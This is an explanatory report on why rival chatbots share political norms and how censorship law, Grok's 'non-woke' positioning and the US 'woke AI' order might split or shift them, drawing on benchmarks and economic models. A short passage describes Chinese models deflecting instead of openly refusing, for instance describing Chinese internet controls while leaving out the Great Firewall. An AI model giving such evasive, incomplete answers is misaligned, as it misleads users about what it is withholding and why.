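# Chatbot norms that differ by design or by law: Chinese censorship, Grok and the US order on "woke AI"

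## What chatbot norms are and why rival models share so many

Chatbots answer written requests using a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous quantities of text to predict which words come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, are competing products, but they tend to give similar answers to political questions, decline similar requests and default to similar positions when nobody has asked them to take a side.

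Rival models do sometimes give different answers. In late February 2026 Musk posted screenshots of chatbots answering whether America is on stolen land. ChatGPT's short answer was yes and Grok's was no. Claude also concluded yes, and Gemini called the answer complex. Musk was advertising a new version of Grok, as Miller (2026) reported in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, and he picked the examples himself, so they don't show how often rival models disagree.

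Three pressures work against this similarity. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 forbid AI services to produce content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). xAI markets Grok as different from its rivals, and a spokesperson told Miller that it was "the only non-woke AI in existence". A 2025 US executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", seeks to limit federal purchases to models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality" (quoted in Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*). These pressures might divide chatbots into lasting camps, move all of them together, or change their answers on only a few topics.

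### Norms, refusals and slant

In this report, a norm is a regular pattern in what a chatbot will say, what it will decline to do, or what position it takes by default. A single answer is not enough to show a norm, because it can be due to chance. When Brookings asked Arya, a chatbot that the social network Gab designed to be conservative, 80 quiz questions three times each, its answers varied on 42.5 percent of the questions.

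A chatbot's default position is the stance it takes when the request doesn't specify one. Suppose many people ask a chatbot for a blog post about AI regulation without saying whether they are for or against it. If most of the posts are hostile to regulation, that is the chatbot's default position on the subject.

In a refusal, the model says explicitly that it will not or cannot help. One Chinese model told Pan and Xu that "as an AI assistant I can only provide objective information". Deflection is harder to spot because the reply withholds help without saying so, for example by sending the user to official channels. Another model, when asked about internet censorship in China, left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues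 (2026) found that Chinese-developed models shifted from refusal towards deflection when the requests were in Chinese. A researcher who counted only refusals would mistake this shift for greater helpfulness.

Slant is a tendency to favour one political side in content, framing or willingness to help. A chatbot can have a slant without ever refusing a request. For example, it might write persuasive essays for both parties but add caveats only to one party's essays.

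Political norms differ from safety norms, such as declining to help someone build a weapon. A cautious model may refuse many requests of every kind, political or not, so a high refusal rate alone doesn't reveal censorship. To separate political refusals from safety refusals, Liu and colleagues matched 58 political requests with 58 non-political harmful ones of similar severity. The two categories still overlap, because the political requests came from a set that includes election manipulation and building a surveillance state, and a developer with no political motive might want a model to refuse those.

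### Four places to install a norm

The earliest is the pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns language. A developer can change a norm here by changing what that text includes. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a pipeline that filters out Russian state propaganda, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses alternatives and so leaves one viewpoint dominant in much Russian-language web text. Governments can also act at this stage without contacting a developer. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that state-controlled media can shape a model's output by shaping the text available for training. Changing a norm this way is slow and expensive, because a developer who wants to revise what a finished model absorbed has to repeat much of the most expensive stage of training on a very large corpus. The main pretraining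 corpus of OLMo 3, an open model, takes up 4.05 terabytes (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*). After training, the norm is part of the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, so every copy of the weights includes it.

The next stage is post-training, in which the developer trains the model further on example conversations and on judgements about which of two answers is better. For OLMo 3, the two datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined came to 3 gigabytes and 810 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the pretraining text. Post-training can also take little computing power. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes changing the political stance of four models by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, on a single graphics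 processor. Leading commercial models are far larger, but post-training them still takes days or weeks, while a new pretraining run takes months. The effects remain when the developer publishes the model's weights, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further to try to undo them.

A system prompt is even easier to change. It is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's message, so the operator can edit it in a few minutes and the change takes effect in the next conversation. Published weights don't include it, so whoever runs the model writes a new one. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization and got "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised a fix by morning, and the next day's version gave "sub-replacement fertility rates". Brookings attributes Grok's rightward movement mainly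 to fine-tuning, but an edited system prompt would explain a one-day change at least as well.

Finally, a company can leave the model unchanged and add a filter, a separate program that checks requests on their way in or answers on their way out. Building and running a filter costs money, but adding a phrase to a blocklist takes moments. A filter can block or replace an answer, but it can't change the slant of an essay it lets through. Filters also stay on the company's servers when it releases the model's weights, so they affect only the provider's own service, as Liu and colleagues point out. Chinese companies use filters alongside changes to their training data. Outsiders often can't tell which of the two produced a given refusal, and the experiments of Liu and colleagues couldn't separate them either.

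### How alike the models are

Rival chatbots mostly end up with similar norms, even though different companies build them and can intervene at many points. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence, using a test based on real requests for chatbots to write something.

The researchers drew 212 political issues and 3,916 templates, such as a request to write a blog about some issue, from 1.77 million opening messages in real conversations. Combining every template with a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable wording of each issue gives 2,490,576 possible prompts. They ran a sample of 636,000 on ten models from six families, including GPT-4o-mini, Grok-3-mini, Meta's Llama and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. Another language model then sorted every reply on a five-step scale from purely favourable to purely unfavourable, with a sixth category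 for refusals. It made mistakes about degree but almost never classified a favourable text as unfavourable.

When prompts were worded neutrally, each model took a single stance in at least half of its replies on more than 70 percent of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues. Röttger and colleagues compared the models using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between two distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The models' stances were close but not identical, with every pair averaging below 0.03 across all the issues. If there were only two stances, a model that took one of them in 60 percent of its replies and a model that took it in 40 percent would be about 0.03 apart by the standard formula.

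The least similar pair was DeepSeek and one of the Qwen models, both Chinese, so overall similarity did not follow country of origin. Models did differ by country on particular topics, though. They varied most on China's political system and its internet restrictions. DeepSeek and Qwen often wrote favourably about the political system and neutrally about the restrictions, while the other models were more negative about both.

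Instructions could shift the models' default stances, but not always. GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently favourable texts on 167 of the 212 issues when the prompt called the issue a good idea, and consistently unfavourable ones on 197 when the prompt called it a bad idea. Stronger defaults were harder to shift. These instructions came from the user, but a company that tries to change a norm through the system prompt alone may well have the same difficulty.

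The test covers only English and includes neither Claude nor Gemini, and its newest replies date from July 2025. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to the Swedish election with newer models and found Grok further from the others.

Researchers also dispute how much agreement is too much. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the verdict can change drastically with the baseline, meaning the amount of agreement one would expect anyway. One such dispute concerns creative writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared replies to 100 open-ended requests and found that models from different families often produced strikingly similar texts, sometimes sharing whole phrases. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the software used to score similarity makes any two answers to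 the same request look alike. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent passed the threshold for convergence. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the objection explains only part of the effect. IssueBench avoids this problem because it compares stances instead of wording, but 25 of its issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as murder and white supremacy, on which anyone would expect models to agree.

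### Why rivals end up alike

The obvious explanation for rival models' shared norms is that companies train them on large portions of the same public internet, with Reddit and Wikipedia among the leading sources, according to Brookings. More surprisingly, models trained on separate datasets also seem to turn out much alike. Ceron and colleagues chose three models because their training corpora do not overlap. The texts in those corpora still expressed very similar stances on eight policy issues, from migration to the welfare state, and in every dataset left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones, by factors between 1.66 and about 6.3. Across the issues, stances in the data correlated with stances in the models at 0.88, and most of the models already showed this link before post-training. A correlation over eight issues can't prove that the data caused the models' stances, but it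 does suggest that a company could collect its own web text and still end up with a model with much the same stances.

Post-training also makes rival models more alike, because human raters score candidate answers and developers everywhere ask them to look for roughly the same virtues. Brookings recommends drawing raters from a wider range of political and geographic backgrounds. Training for these virtues may itself give models a political lean. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which models trained to be truthful tended to come out left of centre. They also suggest that models may favour same-sex marriage because OpenAI and others trained them, without any partisan aim, to encourage fairness and kindness.

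Companies also fear the same lawsuits and bad publicity. Google faced such publicity when Gemini generated historically inaccurate pictures of Nazis and of America's founders, which conservatives took as proof of a "woke" agenda. This caution probably explains one of the most uniform results in the Brookings tests. When asked to rate Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100, nearly every chatbot gave both parties 50 or gave no rating. Arya, whose makers were courting a conservative audience, gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70.

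Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, would copy norms most directly. A company that trains on a rival's answers gets the rival's hedges and refusals along with its skill. It is hard to know how often this happens, because companies have little reason to admit it. In a Washington Post investigation, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, even Grok and Arya leaned left more often than not. Training on rivals' outputs would produce that pattern, but so would training on the same web text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models on multiple-choice tests. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public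 statement linking the two. Distillation could explain the match, and so could an undisclosed earlier model that both were built from.

Copying can also happen by accident, as text written by chatbots spreads across the web. Grok wrote an encyclopedia, Grokipedia, which has over a million articles. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) notes that future models may train on them. The study also had four models, including Grok, judge articles about 1,394 politicians, and all four rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia.

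Models may be converging partly because they are becoming more capable. Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. The questions in the study had right answers, which most political questions lack, so the result applies to norms only by analogy.

### What follows when every model shares a norm

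A user whose chatbot refuses to help draft a petition can quickly switch to a rival, unless all the rivals refuse too. Researchers who study automated hiring call this kind of uniform rejection systemic exclusion. Kim and colleagues simulated it with twenty firms that each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3 percent (0.75 to the twentieth power) expected if the firms had chosen applicants independently. Some of those applicants were presumably a bad fit for the job, which any competent screener would notice, so not all of the gap is harm.

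A shared slant has a similar effect. On 17 of the 20 issues for which Röttger and colleagues had the views of US voters, all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The voters were volunteers on a website, and the issues are not a representative sample. Still, a Republican who disliked one model's default on these issues would have found much the same default in the others.

Rival models also make many of the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82. A standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), converts a correlation ρ among n forecasters into an effective number of independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) puts that number at about 1.4 for ten copies of one model. By the same formula, three rival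 chatbots correlated at 0.78 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, so checking one against the other two reveals very little. This can happen even if every company acts sensibly. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker separately and still leave everyone worse off once all of them adopt it, because they then fail together.

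But in the hiring case, other theorists cited by Kim and colleagues argue that shared screening can benefit applicants on average, because roughly the same number of people get hired and those with offers have more of them to choose from. Safety norms need to be shared, because one chatbot's refusal to help with a weapon protects nobody if another chatbot will help. Röttger and colleagues also count racism and domestic violence among the issues where a consistent stance is desirable.

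It is hard to decide which topics a chatbot should treat neutrally. GPT-4o-mini wrote neutral texts about the ethics of abortion but consistently favourable ones about gender-inclusive language, although Americans disagree about both.

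## Telling a split from a shift of the shared centre

The average position of the leading chatbots can shift by the same amount whether all of them move a little or one moves a long way. The norms they share have changed only in the first case, since in the second, users of every other chatbot get the same answers as before. Distinguishing the two cases therefore requires measuring how far apart the models are as well as their average.

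### Centre and spread

Let x(m,i,t) be the position of model m on issue i at time t, expressed as a number on a fixed scale. For a panel of M models, define:

centre: c(i,t) = the mean (or the median) of x(m,i,t) over the M models

spread: D(i,t) = the mean of |x(m,i,t) − x(n,i,t)| over the M(M − 1)/2 pairs of models m and n

Averaging D(i,t) over all the issues gives an overall spread, D(t). Splits, shifts and local exceptions affect these quantities differently:

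- In a split, D(i,t) rises on many issues and stays higher at later dates. The centre need not move. If six models start in the same place, and three then move up by 0.5 while three move down by 0.5, the mean stays put and the spread grows from 0 to 0.6.
- In a shift, c(i,t) moves while D(i,t) stays about the same, because the models have moved together.
- In a local exception, D(i,t) is large on a few issues and small on the rest. The overall spread hides this. With 107 issues, an extra full point of spread on one of them adds less than 0.01 to D(t), so one has to look at the issues one at a time.

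Where "a few" issues become "many" is a matter of judgement.

A single survey can reveal a local exception but not a shift, because a shift is the difference between two dates, c(i,t₂) − c(i,t₁). A survey that finds every chatbot to the left of the voters shows where the centre is, but the centre may have been there for years. Researchers also need at least two dates to identify a split, since models that are far apart today may have been further apart last year. They need a third date to show that the split lasts.

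### Six models before the Swedish election

Bruinsma and colleagues measured the distances between six models shortly before Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. They took 97 propositions from three popular online questionnaires that match voters with parties, and added ten of their own. The propositions cover subjects such as adopting the euro, taxing meat and lowering the age of criminal responsibility. They also translated 77 IssueBench writing tasks into Swedish, ranging from policy briefs to Instagram captions. They combined every task with every proposition in IssueBench's three framings (neutral, favourable and unfavourable), which gave 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 responses in all. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.3, the French model Mistral Large, and the model OpenAI then offered as GPT Chat Latest.

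Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the responses into the same six categories as in IssueBench. A text arguing only for the proposition counts as +2, one mostly for it as +1, a neutral text as 0, one mostly against it as −1 and one only against it as −2. A model's position on a proposition is the average score of its texts, excluding refusals. The researchers compared the models using only the neutral framing.

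They compared each pair of models in two ways. The correlation measures how similarly two models rank the propositions, from most to least supported. The mean absolute difference is the average gap between their positions, the same distance that D uses. Each figure below is the average of a model's five pairings.

| Model | Mean correlation with the others | Mean absolute difference from the others |
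|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.823 | 0.236 |
| Claude | 0.822 | 0.238 |
| DeepSeek | 0.807 | 0.257 |
| Mistral | 0.786 | 0.256 |
| GPT | 0.773 | 0.426 |
| Grok | 0.627 | 0.354 |

The overall spread, found by averaging the last column, is about 0.29 on a scale four points wide. GPT and Grok, the pair furthest apart at 0.568, account for much of it. Without them, the spread among the other four models falls to about 0.18.

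GPT and Grok stand apart from the other models for different reasons. GPT has the largest average difference from the others, but its correlation with them is not much lower than Mistral's. A model that halved every one of Claude's positions would be an extreme case of this pattern, because it would correlate perfectly with Claude and still differ clearly from it. GPT wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 propositions, while no other model did so on more than 43. GPT could still take a side when prompted, arguing for the proposition in 83.3 percent of texts when the prompt called it a good idea and against it in 98 percent when the prompt called it a bad idea. Its distance from the others therefore comes from neutrality, which a reader who saw only the distances could easily mistake for political opposition.

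Grok, by contrast, ranks the propositions differently. The widest gap was over requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, where Grok scored +1.216 and the other five models averaged −0.034. Grok was also more favourable to life sentences for teenagers (+1.067 against +0.358) and to banning burqas in public (+1.364 against +0.537), though the other models also leaned towards both. Its largest differences were on migration, crime and gender. Since its average difference was only 0.354, it must have been fairly close to the others on much of the rest. This looks like a local exception, but a wide one, because migration and crime alone make up about a quarter of the propositions from the questionnaires.

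DeepSeek, the only Chinese model in the study, falls in the same group as Claude, Gemini and Mistral. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) reports that Chinese models such as DeepSeek refuse about a third of requests on topics sensitive in China. Swedish housing benefits and wolf hunting are not among those topics. DeepSeek returned 1,720 blank responses, 7 percent of its total, but all but one carried a marker showing that the model had hit its length limit, so they look like a technical failure rather than censorship.

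The study also measured each model's distance from Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Such differences are hard to detect on this scale because the parties' positions are always −2, −1, +1 or +2, which puts a completely neutral text at least one point away from every party.

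### How one model can move the average

One proposition was that Sweden should introduce a third legal gender. Grok wrote 11 texts only in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 only against, and it refused three times. Its position is (2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.459. The other five models averaged +0.827, so the six-model mean is (5 × 0.827 − 0.459) / 6 = 0.613.

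Suppose Grok had agreed with the others a year earlier and the mean had been 0.827. A researcher tracking only the mean would report that chatbots had become 0.214 points less favourable to a third legal gender, although five of the six had not changed.

One remedy is a leave-one-out centre, which compares each model with the mean of the others. Grok is 1.286 points below the mean of the other five but only 1.072 below the six-model mean, because its own score pulls that mean down. This method works well for measuring Grok's distance from its rivals, but less well for the rivals themselves, because Grok is still included in the mean each is compared with.

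The median is more useful for tracking the shared centre over time. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the other five models all scored exactly 0.827 in 2026. The table compares that year with three invented versions of 2027, which all have the same mean.

| | Grok | Each of the other five | Mean | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | −0.459 | 0.827 | 0.613 | 0.827 | 0.43 |
| 2027: all six move down by 0.2 | −0.659 | 0.627 | 0.413 | 0.627 | 0.43 |
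| 2027: only Grok moves, by 1.2 | −1.659 | 0.827 | 0.413 | 0.827 | 0.83 |
| 2027: the other five move towards Grok by 0.24 | −0.459 | 0.587 | 0.413 | 0.587 | 0.35 |

Only the first version of 2027 is a true shift, since the median falls and the spread stays the same. In the second, only Grok moves away, so the median doesn't change and the spread nearly doubles. This would be a split only if it lasted and also happened on many other issues. In the third, the rivals drift towards Grok, so the centre moves and the spread shrinks, as one would expect if Grok were influencing them.

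The median is also fairly stable on real data. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through twenty political role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven models, including DeepSeek and two versions of Qwen, scored between 24.8 and 38.6, while Grok averaged −7.8. Including Grok lowers the mean from 30.0 to 25.3 but the median only from 28.4 to 27.3. If three of six models moved together, however, the median could move as well, and a researcher would have to look at the individual positions.

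### What can imitate a split or a shift

Bruinsma and colleagues collected all their responses between July 30 and August 12, 2026, so their study covers only one point in time. It can't show whether Grok is moving away from the other models or back towards them. Metaxa and Engler point out that researchers can't find out later how a chatbot would have answered a question nobody asked at the time, so nobody can add an earlier date now. But the study lists its propositions and tasks, so someone could repeat it next year.

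Even with two dates, some of the apparent movement will be noise. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot configurations score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. Claude's and Gemini's own scores from the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points, and Mistral's by 0.55. Different models were mostly 0.67 to 0.88 apart. By this measure, single answers from two identical chatbots would appear about 0.3 points apart. Averaging over 77 texts, as in the Swedish study, reduces this noise, but that study ran each prompt only once per model, so it gives no direct estimate of how much remains.

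Vasilyev also found that answers from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than answers from the same day, most likely because the order of the questions had changed. Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points for every chatbot except Mistral, whose service changed in the middle of the month. Reordering a questionnaire can therefore produce about as much apparent change as several weeks. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers on five days in the week before its successor came out, and a survey run on those days would have recorded a shift that soon disappeared. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) criticises the earlier drift studies it reviews for not stating how small a change they could detect.

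More frequent measurement makes it easier to tell a split from a shift. *Changing Tunes* put 200 political questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks and found a small drift to the right and more hedging. The hedging complicates the comparison, because hedging more moves a model's score towards zero on every issue. If every model hedged more to the same degree, the centre would move and the spread would shrink without any model changing sides.

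The classifier is another source of error. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored all the Swedish texts, including those by a larger Gemini model. The researchers had set aside 540 responses for two human coders, but had not finished checking the classifier's labels against human judgement when they released the study. Röttger and colleagues checked their own classifier, but it was a different model applied to English text. Even mistakes of degree, which were typical of that classifier, would change a score by a full point on the Swedish scale.

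If a classifier misreads every model's texts in the same way, the measured distances between models stay mostly accurate, but the measured centre is wrong. The three AI judges in PoliticsBench gave a deliberately balanced text an average score of +15.5, which is on the left of the scale. This kind of error matters most when comparing surveys from different dates, because replacing the classifier between them may move the measured centre even if the chatbots haven't changed. Rescoring the earlier survey's saved texts with the new classifier would solve the problem.

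Leaving out refusals made little difference in Sweden, where they were 0.9 percent of responses, but it can matter a great deal when the user asks for an opinion. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), scripted users revealed their politics and then asked six systems whether abortion should be legal. The study counts an answer as a refusal if it sets out both sides without endorsing a view. Bruinsma and colleagues would probably have labelled such an answer neutral. Under Timoneda's definition, five of the six systems refused at least 76 percent of the time. Google's Gemma refused every time, so it has no recorded position.

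Scoring refusals as neutral creates a different problem. On a scale from 0 to 10, a system that refuses everyone would then average 5, as would one that gives everyone a balanced view. A system that tells liberals and conservatives what each group wants to hear could also average 5. Timoneda found a similar case in Grok, where the newer of two versions had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion while its average position stayed flat.

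The wording of the task can also push every model in one direction. The study's example of a neutral prompt is "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites a text in favour. No model wrote mostly unfavourable texts on any of the 107 propositions. The five models other than Grok favoured both a third legal gender (+0.827) and the repeal of Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.789), although the two proposals have opposing political aims. Reversing the sign of the repeal score and averaging the two cancels any general tendency to agree with the prompt. The five models then score about 0.02, almost exactly neutral, and Grok scores −1.19. This correction is rough because the two proposals aren't exact opposites, but it suggests that Grok really does differ from the others on gender, while the others' high scores are largely a product of the wording. Researchers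 therefore need to score every proposition in the same political direction before averaging positions across issues to find a shift to the left or right.

A model's apparent politics can depend on the task. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss political questionnaire and found them all clustered on the centre-left. Eight leading models then voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, and most matched centrist parties most closely. A model's place on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted. Grok voted no on 94 percent of the referendums, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. In the Swedish writing tasks, a slightly different version of Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour of 50 propositions, more than any other model.

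Language matters at least as much. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, and on every topic the positions varied more between languages than between models. Some models are much more consistent across languages than others. On the Swiss referendums, Barmettler found that GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages 98 percent of the time, while Mistral did so only 50 percent of the time.

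The language of a test can reverse the direction of a measured change. In *Same Model, Different Politics?*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the Political Compass, a popular ideology test, to three generations of OpenAI models in English and Spanish. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the score on the economic axis moved 0.90 points to the right in English and 0.43 points to the left in Spanish.

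## Why competition and law might split norms or pull them together

Pressure for different political answers splits chatbot norms if companies respond by building different models, and shifts them together if each company keeps one model for all users and they all change their models in the same direction. Companies may also rewrite their policies without changing their models.

### The argument for a split

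The argument has four premises, and the main objection to each comes straight after it.

1. *Some users or states want different norms.* The Chinese government certainly does. American users are a harder case, because in experiments they like balanced answers almost as much as answers from their own side.
2. *A developer can install those norms without damaging the model's other behaviour.* Gab had trouble doing this with Arya, which was the most conservative of the seven chatbots in the Brookings quizzes but also garbled the answer "Strongly agree" into "ly agreeStrong". In the Washington Post's investigation, which Schaul (2026) wrote up in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, its left-leaning arguments outnumbered its right-leaning ones by 12 to 1.
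3. *The norms persist in new versions.* A developer has to post-train every newly pretrained model, and habits can change in the process. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered the Brookings quiz questions, while Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often, even after several nudges.
4. *Enough people use the resulting models.* In February 2026, 44 percent of US adults used ChatGPT, 24 percent used Gemini and only 8 percent used Grok, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). But a rich owner or a government can keep an unpopular model going.

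The premise that developers can install norms cleanly looks weakest for broad changes. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Roose in *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here* that controlling a model's many subtle answers is "a leading-edge technical problem". Narrow changes are probably easier, as DeepSeek's and Qwen's unusual answers about China's political system suggest. A developer who can cleanly change only a few answers will produce a local exception to shared norms.

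Models' norms could also remain very different while hardly anyone used the unusual models. Most users would never notice such a split.

### The argument for a shift

This argument needs only three premises.

1. *Developers sell largely one model everywhere.* Some already make exceptions for big customers. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies, and said that they refused less often when working with classified material.
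2. *A large buyer or a successful rival presses all developers in the same direction.* The US government is one such buyer, but its contracts may be too small to decide what everyone else gets. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had recently won Defense Department contracts worth up to $200 million when the order on "woke AI" came out, according to Roose. For OpenAI that was about 2 percent of a year's revenue, which the company put at $10 billion that June.
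3. *Changing the default costs less than keeping separate versions.* A separate version may consist of one extra paragraph in the system prompt. Someone still has to test it, but writing it costs almost nothing.

Changing the default for everyone is cheaper than keeping a separate version if the company would lose less profit from the change than it would spend building, testing and maintaining that version. Low development and maintenance costs favour keeping separate versions, but the lost profit can be small too. If the new default attracts more customers than it drives away, the company gains from the change and should make it however cheap a separate version would be.

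Companies may also give in to pressure they could easily resist. Roose points out that Meta ended its fact-checking programme in 2025 and YouTube relaxed its rules on election denial in 2023, changes that critics called capitulation to the right.

Pressure from a successful rival is less evident. In Schaul's test, Gemini gave both left- and right-leaning arguments in more than 90 percent of its answers, while 80 percent of the answers from OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning ones. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, told Schaul that he had expected the other companies to have caught up with Gemini. They had little commercial reason to hurry, since ChatGPT had almost twice as many American users as Gemini. The test limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for balance, and OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the results.

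### Changing only the paperwork

A buyer who asks a chatbot company for documents may get them without any change to the chatbot. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) described how organisations adopt the formal procedures that outsiders expect while their daily work continues unchanged. A chatbot company could likewise publish a neutrality policy, run its own bias test and release the model it would have released anyway.

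A company could easily pass its own test for political bias without users noticing any difference. OpenAI and Anthropic both published studies of their models' political bias in late 2025, and Hall objects in *AI's Political Architecture* that both companies used their own models as judges. He and his colleagues had found that models' ratings of slant often differed from those of ordinary Americans. In the autumn of 2025, the Brookings researchers also did not find that mainstream chatbots other than Grok had become meaningfully more conservative under the Trump administration.

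Changes to a chatbot can be superficial. Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, runs on technology from the search company Perplexity. It cited only a handful of outlets, all of them conservative, but its quiz answers were still left of centre.

A change in paperwork can change the model, though. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, a public document describing how they should behave, so editing it may eventually change their answers.

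### Two sellers on a line

For almost a century, economists have studied the choice between copying a rival and moving away from it. In *Stability in Competition* (1929), Harold Hotelling imagined two sellers on a street. Suppose the street is a political line from 0 (left) to 1 (right), with users spread evenly along it. Two chatbots charge the same fixed price, and each user picks the one closer to their own position.

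If the chatbots are at 0.2 and 0.8, each gets half the users. If the one at 0.2 moves to 0.6, it is closer to everyone below 0.7 and gets 70 percent of users. Its rival can then move to 0.59 and get 59.5 percent. The moves stop only when both are at 0.5, because a chatbot that moves from there to 0.4 gets 45 percent instead of half.

Hotelling believed that sellers would also crowd together if they could choose their prices. *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) shows a mistake in his reasoning. He had assumed that buyers' transport costs rise in proportion to distance. In that case, two sellers who are close together but not in the same place have no stable pair of prices, because each can gain by undercutting the other and taking the whole market. The paper then considers costs that rise with the square of the distance. For chatbots, this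 would mean that an answer twice as far from a user's views is four times as annoying.

Let chatbot A stand at a and charge p, while chatbot B stands further right at b and charges q. For a user at x, the total cost of choosing A is p + t(x − a)², where t measures how much politics matters to users. The total cost of choosing B is q + t(x − b)². The two costs are equal for the user at

x* = (a + b)/2 + (q − p) / (2t(b − a))

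Everyone to the left of x* chooses A, so x* is also A's share of the market. If serving another user costs nothing, A's profit is p·x* and B's is q(1 − x*). When each picks its most profitable price given the other's, the prices are

p = t(b − a)(2 + a + b)/3

q = t(b − a)(4 − a − b)/3

Both prices contain the factor b − a, the distance between the chatbots. As the chatbots move closer together, users have less reason to prefer one over the other, and both prices fall towards zero. A's profit is t(b − a)(2 + a + b)²/18, which falls as A moves right towards B. A therefore moves left to 0, and by the same reasoning B moves right to 1.

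| A's position | B's position | A's share | A's price | A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | t | 0.50t |
| 0.2 | 1 | 53% | 0.85t | 0.46t |
| 0.4 | 1 | 57% | 0.68t | 0.39t |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

A wins more users by moving inwards, but it loses more from lower prices than it gains from the extra users.

Consumer chatbots look more like Hotelling's case with fixed prices, because many people use them for free. Business customers do compare prices, but a company that buys a model to write software presumably cares little about how it answers questions about abortion, which makes t small. *Competition in Multi-characteristics Spaces* (Irmen and Thisse, 1998) showed that when products differ in several ways, sellers may differ as much as possible on the feature that matters most to buyers and be similar on the rest. If coding ability matters most for chatbots, their politics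 could easily end up similar.

Still, competition for the middle can't fully explain chatbots' political leanings. It should bring chatbots to the middle of their users' views, but the models in IssueBench were mostly closer to Democratic voters. Either these companies aren't competing much over politics, or they haven't found the middle.

### What newspapers suggest

Newspapers have competed over politics for longer than chatbots have. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) assumes that readers enjoy seeing their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant stories to please them. In its model, when readers share a belief, all the newspapers slant their stories towards it, and competition only lowers the price. When readers disagree, the newspapers divide the market and take extreme positions. A reader with access to all of them could still piece together an unbiased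 picture, which would be much harder with several chatbots that share a slant.

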